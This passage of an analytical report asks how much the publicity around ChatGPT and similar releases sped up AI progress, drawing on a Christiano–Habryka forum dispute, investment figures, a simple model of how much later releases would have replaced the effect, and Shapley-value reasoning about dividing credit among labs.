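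Christiano replied that the models had improved a lot in the meantime. This fits the experience of one commenter, who had run some small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine's conversation from a person's, on the older text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results. When he tried ChatGPT on its first day, it seemed clearly better at dialogue. If a hit chatbot needed the models of late 2022, the opportunity didn't exist for most of the two and a half years in which other companies were said to have ignored it.

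### From dollars to weeks

Christiano asked Habryka how much money he thought was going into AI. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. His $10 billion estimate of ChatGPT's impact was 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which he thought was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years. He raised the estimate by half after seeing the UBS report.

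This cleared up some of the disagreement. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He had objected that effects of this size, added up over every important event, would far exceed the total investment to be explained. But $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion is only 2 to 5 per cent, and he said he'd probably be happy to agree to that.

They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.

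| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2–5% of the total | $10 billion |
| Speed-up from a rise of that size | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if it lasts one year | 3–5 times as much per dollar as other AI money |
| Speed-up from the whole release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka had two main reasons for his higher figure. He expected a good part of the money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

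We can estimate roughly how much each reason contributes. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. To reach 8 to 16, the small chance of a huge race effect has to add another five or six. A 10 per cent chance of bringing AGI forward by a year would add about five weeks. Habryka didn't give a probability, so it's hard to say whether five or six weeks is too high.

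The first reason is also uncertain. Microsoft funded OpenAI, which was openly trying to build AGI. But much of Google's and Microsoft's work in 2023 was adding chatbots to search engines and office software, and Habryka himself guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up progress only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research.

The two totals may also measure slightly different things. Christiano was estimating how much later AGI would arrive if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, so his 1 to 4 weeks already allows for later releases and we shouldn't discount it again. Habryka based his estimate on the extra investment and didn't explicitly subtract what GPT-4 would have done. If he left this out, and GPT-4 would have produced 70 per cent of the effect anyway, his 8 to 16 weeks falls to between 2.4 and 4.8, which is mostly within Christiano's range.

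In a footnote he added long after the original post, Christiano also said that bringing a ChatGPT-style wake-up forward by a week was not a major harm and might even be good, because people were doing so little per week to reduce AI risk in 2018.

### How much money there was

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four big technology companies had each put $50 billion into AI in 2023, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company could have hired about 55,000 people. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 staff each, by the commenter's count, and $50 billion was more than most of them made in profit. The commenter guessed that all the major companies together put in about $50 billion.

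Later figures suggest that Habryka's estimate was right for the new companies but too high for the old ones. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies at about $96 billion in 2023, very close to his $100 billion. No one publishes a comparable figure for what Google or Microsoft spend on AI internally. But Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together had about $150 billion of capital spending that year, including warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. That total excludes research salaries, but the $400 billion at the top of Habryka's range still looks implausible.

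Adding the commenter's $50 billion for the established companies to $96 billion for the new ones gives a total of about $146 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 7 per cent of that, and at Christiano's conversion rate it would bring AGI about three weeks closer. But a smaller total also makes the extra $10 billion less plausible. By Habryka's own method, products would account for only about $37 billion of variation, and ChatGPT would have to explain 27 per cent of it.

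The AI Index also shows that it can be misleading to look only at investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. That investment rose by about $22 billion in 2023, more than double Habryka's estimate, to reach about $25 billion, roughly eight times the previous year's total. Private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly, however, because investors put nearly $30 billion less into everything else in AI. Some of the new money for generative AI might otherwise have gone to other AI companies. But rising interest rates were hurting start-ups of every kind, and AI investment might have fallen much further without ChatGPT.

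### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Dario Amodei has said the company held Claude back because it was worried about starting a race.

In March 2023, people on the same forum argued about how much credit Anthropic deserved for holding Claude back. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic could have had the publicity and investment for itself. The commenter also argued that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, the huge wave of hype wouldn't have happened "at least for a while", because Anthropic hadn't released Claude.

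This is a good argument for giving more weight to the attention ChatGPT drew. The lab nearest to releasing something similar had decided not to, so looking only at what rivals could do would underestimate how long a similar release would have taken without ChatGPT. Claude also couldn't easily have replaced ChatGPT later, because Anthropic deployed it only after the gap with publicly available systems had narrowed, and ChatGPT did much to narrow that gap. Without ChatGPT, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep waiting, though it might not have waited long, because it was a young company that needed a lot of money.

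But Anthropic's decision also counts against premise 4. In most of the cases so far, we have had to imagine what would have happened without the first release, but here a company actually withheld one. Three to five months later, another company released a chatbot, and the world became extremely excited about chatbots. We don't know how much attention Claude would have got in August 2022, when few people had heard of Anthropic, but any excitement that Anthropic prevented that summer came within months anyway.

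Anthropic's restraint may not even have prevented a race. Another participant in the forum discussion suspected, with only about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed.

Later reporting makes something like this claim more plausible. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had told its staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within about two weeks, because executives worried that a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready. The Atlantic reported later that year that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had circulated at OpenAI. Hearing a rumour isn't the same as seeing a demonstration, and neither report shows that Claude was the deciding factor. But if OpenAI did rush because of Claude, then a model the public doesn't know about can speed up a race. The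 first commenter accepted that this could happen, and ranked the possibilities from best to worst: a well-kept secret, a secret that competitors find out about, a public demonstration, and a full release.

The reports also suggest that OpenAI's executives thought they were replaceable. They hurried the release because they expected someone else to get the attention first. They may have been wrong, since the rival they had heard about was holding back, but they could judge better than most people how close their rivals were.

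### Three and a half months to GPT-4

Christiano was forecasting when he said that the gap would probably have closed at the GPT-4 release. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT.

GPT-4 is a good candidate for a replacement because ChatGPT didn't cause it to exist. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT. GPT-4 was also much more capable than the model behind ChatGPT, so it would have shown people even more clearly that they had underestimated AI.

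If the free chat page was what made ChatGPT famous, though, a better model alone wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI had released GPT-3 through a service for developers, and the general public largely ignored it. Had OpenAI released GPT-4 the same way, the public might have remained unaware for much longer than three and a half months. But according to the Times report, before the rush in November OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. If so, ChatGPT's most likely replacement was a stronger chatbot from the same company a few months later.

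Microsoft's Bing chatbot might have come sooner still. Microsoft opened it to some users on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. Jordi Ribas, one of the executives in charge, wrote that OpenAI had shown Microsoft the new model the previous summer. Microsoft therefore already had something to build on when ChatGPT came out, although ChatGPT's success may well have made it hurry.

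GPT-4 and the new Bing both depended on OpenAI, so they count as replacements for ChatGPT only if we imagine OpenAI deciding against that one early release. If we imagine OpenAI becoming as cautious as Anthropic was, neither would have come out when it did, and the next candidates are much weaker. Google had a capable chatbot but hadn't opened it to the general public. Meta had put a science-writing model called Galactica online in November 2022 but took the demonstration down three days later, after people complained that it made things up. A start-up called Character.AI had offered chatbots to the public since September but had caused far less excitement. The attention that depended on OpenAI's whole approach to releases therefore deserves a good deal more weight than the attention that depended on ChatGPT coming out in November.

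### What Google and Microsoft did

The arms race that Habryka described is well documented. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

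On 23 January, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion, and two weeks later it launched the new Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know the company had made Google dance.

Microsoft's $10 billion does not confirm Habryka's figure of $10 billion, because the Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, more than a month before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about more money. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or helped to close the deal, but it can't have been the reason the talks began. South Korea's AI programme after AlphaGo was a similar case, since officials had been preparing it before the match.

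Google's response looks more like a real effect of the publicity. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model Google had shown off in May 2021, so for more than a year and a half Google had the technology for a public chatbot and chose not to release one. Google learned from ChatGPT that people wanted to use chatbots and that a competitor was willing to take the risk, but it learned little about how to build one. Even without ChatGPT, however, the new Bing would have directly threatened Google's main business, and Google would probably have declared its code red then. If so, ChatGPT brought Google's response forward by a couple of months, or somewhat more if Microsoft would have taken longer without ChatGPT.

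The large companies' budgets changed more slowly than their priorities. The four companies spent $150 billion on capital projects in 2023, roughly the same as in 2022, then nearly $250 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Spending did shift towards AI within the flat 2023 total, since Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue grew from $3.6 billion to $18.4 billion in the year to January 2024. But most of the growth in capital spending came after GPT-4, Claude and several other models were public, so the executives who approved the larger budgets had plenty of evidence besides ChatGPT that AI was worth buying chips for.

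This makes it harder to credit ChatGPT with the spending boom, but a delay of three and a half months could still have made a difference. Large companies tend to set their budgets once a year, and one that misses the January budget may have to wait for the next.

Besides the extra speed, Habryka said he worried that regulation would be harder in a world where Google and Microsoft were both "doubling down on AI", and he expected both companies to be less careful than the labs then in the lead. Another commenter was less sure that regulation would be harder, because large companies often like rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and because a sudden run of startling products could frighten the public into supporting regulation. If attention to AI also brings rules that slow it down, the net acceleration is smaller than the investment figures suggest. Neither Habryka's estimate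 nor Christiano's includes this effect separately.

### A later and more abrupt awakening

Christiano's overhang argument goes further than his point about GPT-4. If ChatGPT moved investment forward by only a few months, holding it back would at least have gained those months. Christiano thinks most of that gain would have disappeared, because people would have had more catching up to do once they noticed how good AI had become.

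He makes the same argument about the cost of training. He would rather the first AI powerful enough to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company that has been spending $1 billion on a model can multiply that by ten more easily than one already spending $10 billion, and its models might then improve very suddenly. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he values extra time now less than extra time later.

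ChatGPT is some evidence for this. People had paid little attention to several years of progress in language models, and then many noticed within weeks. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, part of the surprise would have come earlier, and ChatGPT might have caused a smaller shock.

However, closing the gap in people's expectations doesn't by itself make up for the delay. Suppose investors would spend $110 billion a year after ChatGPT and $100 billion a year without it. If GPT-4 raises spending to $110 billion a year three and a half months later, investors will still have spent $2.9 billion less in total. To make up the difference, they would have to spend more than $110 billion a year for a while. They might, if they were shocked enough or afraid of having fallen behind. But Christiano doesn't estimate how much more they would spend, and the increase would need to be large to offset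 most of the delay.

Some of the resources that speed up AI progress would not be ready if people became excited about AI later. One reason to expect a rapid catch-up after a delay is that chips keep getting better, so the same money buys more computing power. But in another forum discussion, someone pointed out that Nvidia and its suppliers invested more in chip design and production because of the race that followed ChatGPT. If the race had started later, fewer and perhaps slower chips would have been available for catching up. There would also have been fewer trained engineers, since they need time to learn the work. An overhang is likely to be largest for things that improve whether or not anyone is excited about AI.

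The argument would also justify nearly any acceleration if taken far enough, on the grounds that a later one would be worse. It is strongest when the delay would end soon anyway and the time gained would mostly be wasted. Christiano believed both were true of the years before ChatGPT. Someone who expected governments or safety researchers to use an extra year well could accept everything he says about overhangs and still prefer the delay.

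The assessment also depends on which harm we are estimating. If the public reacts more abruptly when it notices AI later, holding back ChatGPT might have hardly changed the date of AGI but still made its arrival more dangerous, because people would have had less time to adapt. The timing of publicity can therefore matter even where, after the counterfactual discount, publicity does little to accelerate capabilities.

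### Fundamentals and luck

Christiano thought the dispute reflected a more general disagreement. He tended to believe that fundamentals mattered more, while Habryka tended to see events as "more contingent and random". By fundamentals he seems to have meant things like better models, better chips and the money that customers would pay for useful AI. He said he found Habryka's way of assigning causes implausible for other technologies as well.

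Habryka based his argument on the idea that a few events have most of the influence. The effects of products tend to be *heavy-tailed*, meaning the largest can be many times bigger than a typical one. He argued that anyone who picks out the single biggest event therefore has a decent chance of underestimating its effect.

There's some truth in this, but picking out the biggest success after the fact can also lead us to exaggerate. In the music experiment, listeners in the world where "Lockdown" came first couldn't know that it had flopped in another. Likewise, we have seen only the world in which ChatGPT came first. Its very large audience shows that the release was a big event, but not that those people would have stayed away otherwise.

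The experiment also suggests how both of them could be partly right. Luck strongly affected which song won, but every world had a hit. By late 2022, several AI companies had good models, access to them was cheap, and the public didn't know how good they were, so some chatbot was very likely to become famous. Which company would release it, and in which month, depended on decisions that could easily have gone the other way, such as Anthropic's choice to wait and OpenAI's choice to hurry.

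Habryka's view is therefore strongest on who led the race and how careful they were. If Google had released the first famous chatbot, OpenAI might have had less money and influence, possibly for years. On total investment in AI, the evidence supports Christiano's view. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and reportedly planned to offer it as a chatbot, Microsoft was already negotiating to invest more, and the biggest increases in spending came a year or more later. Only race effects could plausibly raise the acceleration to Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks. He worried about Google and Microsoft but didn't estimate how likely such effects were.

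## Calculating how much weight attention keeps

Premise 4 is that no later event would make up for the missing attention. In most of the cases so far, a later event probably would have made up for some of it. How much this matters depends on how soon the later event comes and how much bigger it gets when the first one is missing. The simple model below combines these two factors. It is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has measured its inputs for AI.

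### From a delay to a weight

Suppose a release brings 100 extra engineers into AI, and they stay until month H, when we stop counting. A comparable release comes out T months later, whether or not the first one did, so its existence alone doesn't show that it replaces anything. The make-up share, r, is how many more engineers the second release brings in when the first is missing than when it isn't, divided by 100.

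If the first release happens, it supplies 100 × H months of engineers' work. If it doesn't, the later release supplies an extra 100 × r engineers for the remaining H − T months. The retained weight, w, is the part that the later release fails to make up:

w = 1 − r × (H − T) ÷ H

In the earlier example, a famous lab's announcement in January drew 100 engineers, and without it an obscure lab's announcement in June would have drawn 60 more than it did. Over 36 months, the January announcement keeps a weight of 1 − 0.6 × 31 ÷ 36, or about 0.48. Without the five-month delay, the weight would be 0.40.

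We seldom know when the next comparable release would have come, so the model treats the wait as random. Every month has the same chance of bringing one, however long we have already waited. If the average wait is m months, the chance that nothing comparable has come by month t is e^(−t/m). Adding up these chances from month 0 to month H gives the average number of months, within the period we count, before a replacement arrives:

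average delay within the period = m × (1 − e^(−H/m))

Putting this in place of T gives the general formula:

w = 1 − r[1 − (m/H)(1 − e^(−H/m))]

With H at 36 months, the weights are:

| Make-up share r | Average wait of 4 months | Average wait of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

A rediscovered idea is the case where r is 1, and its weight of 0.11 matches the earlier calculation with a fixed four-month delay. For the longer wait, the model gives 0.52, which is less than 24 ÷ 36, or 0.67, because some waits are much shorter than 24 months and the 22 per cent that last beyond month 36 count only up to that month.

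So ideas and attention don't need different formulas. Attention keeps its full weight only if r is zero. With an average wait of four months, the weight stays above 0.95 only if r is below about 6 per cent. In Hill and Stein's protein races, r was probably at least 21 per cent for citations. An AI release with an r of 21 per cent would keep a weight of 0.81.

When the wait is short, the make-up share, r, matters much more than the exact length of the wait. If r is 0.5, halving the wait from four months to two lowers the weight only from 0.56 to 0.53, while halving r raises it to 0.78. Whether a rival was three months behind or six may therefore matter less than the size of r.

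### Surprises, new audiences and races

The make-up share is close to 1 when publicity corrects a mistake, as Christiano thought ChatGPT had. After one famous chatbot, the next can surprise investors only with its own improvements. Without the first, the next would also have revealed the earlier progress, and the same extra spending, say $10 billion a year, would have started then.

Christiano's overhang argument goes a little further. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he thinks the effects of a later awakening "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down. His judgement includes benefits to safety research, so we can't convert "most" into a make-up share. In the model, if the correction comes three and a half months late and we count three years, investors must spend $11.1 billion more a year, instead of $10 billion, to cancel the delay fully. To catch up within one year, they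 must spend $14.1 billion more. In both cases r is above 1 and the weight is zero. A modest overreaction can therefore cancel the delay if it lasts long enough.

The make-up share is zero when the effects of publicity add up. Suppose a lab's talk at one university persuades three students to work on AI, and another lab's talk at a different university a month later persuades three more. Cancelling the first talk wouldn't lead the second to persuade any more students, so the first keeps full weight even if labs give such talks every month. If both talks were at the same university, though, the keenest students would probably have gone to the second if the first had been cancelled, and r would be much higher.

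Large AI releases reach many of the same investors and engineers, who hear about AI again within weeks. Publicity more plausibly deserves full weight when it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing, or when it arrives just before a decision that won't soon be revisited, such as a government's five-year budget.

In a race, the make-up share can fall below zero. Suppose a release brings in 100 engineers and also prompts a rival to make its next product more ambitious, and that product brings in 50 more engineers than it would have otherwise. Then r is −0.5, and the first release deserves more than full weight. A short wait before the rival's product raises this weight instead of lowering it, from 1.24 to 1.44 in the table, because the bigger product is out for more of the period. But if the rival would have launched the same product later anyway, the race has changed only the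 timing.

A single release can have all these effects at once. Suppose a release attracts 100 engineers, 70 of whom come because they are surprised and would otherwise have come after the next release. The other 30 would never have come otherwise, and a race makes the next release bring in 10 more. The make-up share is then (70 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.47 for a four-month wait.

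There is a rough way to estimate r when two releases are equally striking. The second would have done as well as the first if it had come out alone, so

r = 1 − (second release's effect ÷ first release's effect)

If the second release gets as big a response as the first, r is zero, and if it gets none, r is 1. Equally striking releases are hard to find. The falls in share prices after DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 would give an r of about 0.93 for Nvidia and slightly less than zero for SoftBank, but the releases differed too much for this to work, and share prices don't measure effort.

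The formula also includes only one later release. If comparable releases keep coming and each makes up half of what is still missing, little will be missing after a year or two. With a release every four months on average, the effect is the same as making up everything after an average of eight months, so the weight is 0.22 instead of the 0.56 in the table. With 24 months between releases, it is 0.70 instead of 0.76.

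Which version is better depends on why the first later release replaced only half the effect. If half the investors were too busy to notice that release, they may well notice the next one. But if half the effect came from giving one company a lead, more releases by other companies may never replace that half. Releases that people called "DeepSeek moments" came about four and a half months apart on average, so the choice of version could make a big difference to an estimate for R1.

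### When each boost fades

So far we have assumed that the engineers stay until we stop counting. In practice, excitement wears off, and some of the engineers and investors leave AI.

Suppose instead that each engineer stays for a year on average. The first release supplies 100 years of work in total. Without it, the next comparable release would supply an extra 100 × r years of work, only later. If we count for long enough to include all of both, the difference is 100 × (1 − r) years, and the length of the wait no longer matters:

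w → 1 − r

If r is 1, the weight tends to zero, because the same 100 years of work get done either way and the first release only moves them m months earlier. Over 36 months the weight stays above zero, because some of the later work falls outside the period. It is 0.03 for an average wait of four months and 0.36 for 24 months, compared with 0.11 and 0.52 when the engineers stayed to the end.

The earlier model also tends to 1 − r if we count for long enough, but for a different reason. When the engineers never leave, the first release's gain of m months of work is permanent but becomes a small share of a growing total. When they do leave, a full replacement eventually cancels the whole gain.

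A change in timing can still bring some AI systems sooner. A company about to train an important model may finish sooner if its engineers arrive four months earlier. A model trained ten years later would probably arrive on about the same date, since by then the engineers would have done the same amount of work in both cases. But the months gained at the start might never be lost if early progress speeds up later progress, for instance if the early engineers build tools that make everyone after them faster.

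For publicity that fades, it's better to follow Christiano and say how much effort moved, and by how long, than to give a single weight. A weight of 0.03 sounds negligible, but it leaves out the timing of the work, which is what capabilities acceleration is about.

### Two causes of one effect

The retained weight is a *marginal effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without one particular event, given everything else. Marginal effects can look strange when several events contribute to the same result.

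The philosopher Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, discusses two men who shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither man made the victim worse off, although together they did. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on dividing credit for good and bad outcomes, makes the same point about calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so the marginal effect of each was zero.

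The opposite happens when both causes are necessary. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) give the example of two farmers moving a rock that is too heavy for one person. If either farmer were absent, the rock would stay where it is, so each has a marginal effect of one moved rock, even though together they move only one.

Companies' contributions to AI publicity can duplicate each other or depend on each other. If two labs are about to release equally good chatbots in the same week, and either would bring 100 engineers into AI, each lab's marginal effect is close to zero. If one company has the only good model, another has the only popular website to put it on, and both are needed to attract the 100 engineers, each company's marginal effect is 100.

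The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, avoids totals that don't match. We imagine adding the causes one at a time, record how much each one adds when its turn comes, and average this over every possible order. With two causes, this is the average of what one adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the general formula:

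Shapley value of cause i = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of causes, S is any group of causes other than i (including the empty group), |S| is the size of that group, and v is the effect that a group has by itself. The part with the exclamation marks is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. The Shapley values always add up to the total effect.

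We can suppose that the January announcement alone brings in 100 engineers, the June announcement alone brings in 70, and both together bring in 110. January adds 100 engineers if counted first and 40 if counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 70. June adds 70 if counted first and 10 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 40.

| Case | Total engineers | Marginal effects | Shapley values |
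|---|---|---|---|
| Either event is enough | 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Both events are necessary | 100 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| January and June announcements | 110 | 40 and 10 | 70 and 40 |

The top two rows have the same Shapley values, but a lab that holds back would achieve nothing in one case and prevent the whole effect in the other.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern introduced another measure, which does distinguish these two cases. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it counts how many other changes are needed before an event makes a difference. The score is usually 1 ÷ (1 + the number of changes). If either of two events is enough, we must remove one before the other matters, so each scores a half. If both are necessary, each scores 1. But these scores don't have to add up to the total, and are better for ranking causes than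 for estimating the size of an effect.

### Credit and decisions

A lab deciding whether to publish needs to know the marginal effect, meaning what will change if it publishes. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit or blame among everyone involved, for example when a funder wants to reward several organisations without paying for the same achievement twice.

*Shapley values* argues for using the Shapley value in decisions as well. In one example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity, spends $1 million on bed nets. If it hadn't, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, money it can't use for anything else. The make-up share is therefore 0.5. AMF's marginal effect is $500,000 worth of nets, but its Shapley value is $750,000. The aid department gets the other $250,000 of credit for money it didn't have to spend. A donor who wants more people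 to have nets should use the marginal effect of $500,000.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends judging actions by their marginal effects, using an example of Parfit's. A hundred people will die unless all four available rescuers go to help them, but one of the four could save fifty other people alone. If the other three are going anyway, that rescuer saves more people by joining them, because the hundred will die otherwise. Dividing the credit equally would favor saving the fifty, because it counts joining the group as saving only 25 people.

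The strongest argument on the other side concerns what happens when everyone reasons this way. In another example from *Shapley values*, twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100, which fails if anyone leaves, or each do separate work worth 10, for a total of 200. If all twenty have joined the project, each sees that leaving would lose 100 and gain 10, so they all stay. Each person's Shapley value in the project is only 5, so if they compared Shapley values instead, they would leave to do the separate work.

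Considering marginal effects isn't a mistake here, since one person leaving alone would make things worse. The twenty people need to leave together. Parfit points out that what you do is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. In a 1984 book he argued that people make a mistake when they ignore the effects of what they do together. By 1988 he thought he had been wrong, and that we can work out what each person should do without appealing to those effects.

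If two labs are about to release equivalent chatbots, each release may have a marginal effect of zero while the two together have an effect of 100 engineers. A lab acting alone should use zero, but two labs negotiating an agreement to wait should use 100, because the agreement would remove both releases.

The zero also depends on the other lab being certain to go ahead. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it will hold back too, then holding back prevents 10 engineers from joining, on average. Parfit points out that when trying for the better outcome requires no sacrifice, even a slight chance that others will do the same is reason enough to try. But a company that waits does give something up, and that loss may outweigh the benefit of this small chance.

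One lab may also release only because it expects the other to, in which case the two releases aren't independent causes. In one version of the shooting, the two men agree beforehand that both will fire, and neither would have fired alone. Each man's agreement then makes a difference, because it makes the other more likely to shoot. OpenAI reportedly hurried to release a chatbot before a rival did, which may be an example of this. If one company's plans lead another to release sooner, we can't take the second company's release as given when we calculate the first company's effect.

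Attempts to measure real interactions run into the same problem. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) considers two agents that accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing still between them. The study's measure compares how much room the third agent has with how much it would have if one of the others behaved normally. Each moving agent scores zero, because the other would cause a collision anyway. The study recommends measuring the group's responsibility in such cases.

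Shapley values are also much harder to estimate. Côté and Steuwer accept them as the right solution in principle for charities whose work has an effect only on a large scale, but say that applying them takes far more information than anyone has about aid. The problem would be just as bad for AI releases. We need to imagine only one history that didn't happen to estimate the marginal effect of R1, but to divide the credit among R1 and the four later Chinese releases that also became famous, we need the effect of all 32 possible combinations of the five, of which we have seen only one.

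The answer also depends on how we count the participants. *Shapley values* describes a charity whose reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations, using clinics that the government has paid for. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If we split the government into ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, though nobody has done anything differently. The marginal effect of the reminders is 500,000 in both cases. OpenAI could likewise count as one participant in the ChatGPT release or as several teams, and Microsoft might count as another participant for providing computers.

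Still, Shapley values can help with the disagreement about fundamentals and luck. Suppose a famous chatbot needs a good language model, and three companies could each turn one into a product. Another of the essay's examples has the same structure, with one organisation that has a job to fill and three people who could do it. The organisation gets 75 per cent of the credit and each applicant gets about 8 per cent. By analogy, most of the credit for the chatbot boom would go to whatever made good models possible, even though one company's product got nearly all the attention. Any one company's marginal effect would be zero as long as the other two were ready to go ahead.

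### How many large effects can fit

Christiano had objected that effects as large as Habryka's $10 billion would add up to more than the total. He later corrected this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Variances have to add up to the total, but effect sizes don't. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far something typically is from its average. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, that could come from 100 independent events that each move it up or down by $10 billion. The sizes of these effects add up to $1 trillion, but some events raise investment while others lower it, so they partly cancel out. In billions of dollars, each event adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the variance, so all 100 add 10,000, and the square root of that is the standard deviation of 100.

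This makes Habryka's estimate easier to believe. If we treat his $50 billion to $125 billion of variation due to products as standard deviations, an effect of $10 billion explains only 0.6 to 4 per cent of the variance, which leaves room for many other events of the same size.

The correction works only if the events are independent. If ChatGPT made the next few releases bigger, as in a race, their effects would tend to go in the same direction, and we couldn't just add the variances. The correction also doesn't show whether the $10 billion would have come anyway, because an effect can be small enough to fit within the total and still be almost completely replaceable.

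### Discounting only once

The retained weight applies to a release's gross effect, meaning the effort it brought in before subtracting what later releases would have brought in anyway. This has already been subtracted from many estimates, including Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks for ChatGPT. Multiplying his estimate by 0.11 would discount it twice and give about one to three days, which nobody in the dispute believed.

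This mistake is easy to make with forecasts. Suppose investors spend $110 billion in the year after a release, and analysts had forecast $106 billion. If the analysts assumed the usual number of exciting releases, their forecast already includes whatever would probably have replaced this one, so the extra $4 billion needs no further discount. If we instead compare the $110 billion with the previous year's $100 billion, the extra $10 billion is a gross effect, and it also includes any growth unrelated to the release.

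We can make the opposite mistake with a race by counting it twice. Habryka's $10 billion already included the arms race between Google and Microsoft, so giving ChatGPT a weight above 1 for setting off that race would count it again. A Shapley value shouldn't be multiplied by a retained weight either, because its calculation already accounts for the other causes in a different way.

An estimate should subtract effort that only moves from one AI company to another before applying the weight. Of the 20 engineers the new company hired, for example, only 5 were new to AI. With a make-up share of 0.5 and an average wait of four months, the weight is 0.56, which reduces those 5 to about 3. The make-up share should then compare only engineers who are new to AI, since the next release would also have taken some of its staff from other AI companies.

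## What follows for safety papers and evaluations

A safety team could accept that publicity deserves no counterfactual discount and still have more reason to worry about what is in its papers than about who notices them. Suppose a safety paper's method would bring powerful AI ten days closer if nobody else would ever have found it, and the paper's publicity would bring powerful AI six hours closer. If a rival would have found the method four months later, the method's effect falls to about 26 hours. The publicity's effect, with no discount, is still six hours, less than a quarter as much.

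### How much safety research speeds up AI

Christiano thinks safety research usually has a small effect on capabilities. In a comment on the forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said he expected that if 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would probably add only about 3 per cent, because extra researchers in a crowded field achieve less and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so they should add less still. He called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

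If powerful AI is ten years away, a 1 per cent speed-up brings it about five weeks closer. That is less than an hour for each of 1,000 safety researchers if divided equally, but an equal division is unrealistic. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publishing decisions to have most of the impact, and they warn that a team can't conclude from five harmless minor papers that a major one will be harmless too.

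Another commenter doubted that the number of researchers was the right measure, because some of the most valuable ideas in AI seemed to come from people worried about safety. The commenter thought these people were unusually good at picturing what AGI would be like. The commenter gave Christiano's early work on human feedback as a prime example, and said interpretability might become another by helping people invent better architectures. The commenter linked to the paper by Fu and colleagues, who had used the induction-heads work in this way.

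Christiano replied that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field consistently overrates them compared with paying for a bigger model. He thought that people who cared about safety had sped up AI almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He didn't count that as a side effect of safety research, because the people who did it were deliberately pursuing a big advance in capabilities.

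GPT-3 may have had much of its effect as a demonstration. Other companies already knew how to make a model bigger, and they learned from GPT-3 that it was worth the money. The other commenter also came to worry more about this kind of influence than about technical ideas. To them, safety researchers working quietly on their own ideas seemed fairly harmless, while seeking prestige with the leading labs or trying to draw the whole field's attention to new approaches seemed more damaging.

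### Objecting to the hype

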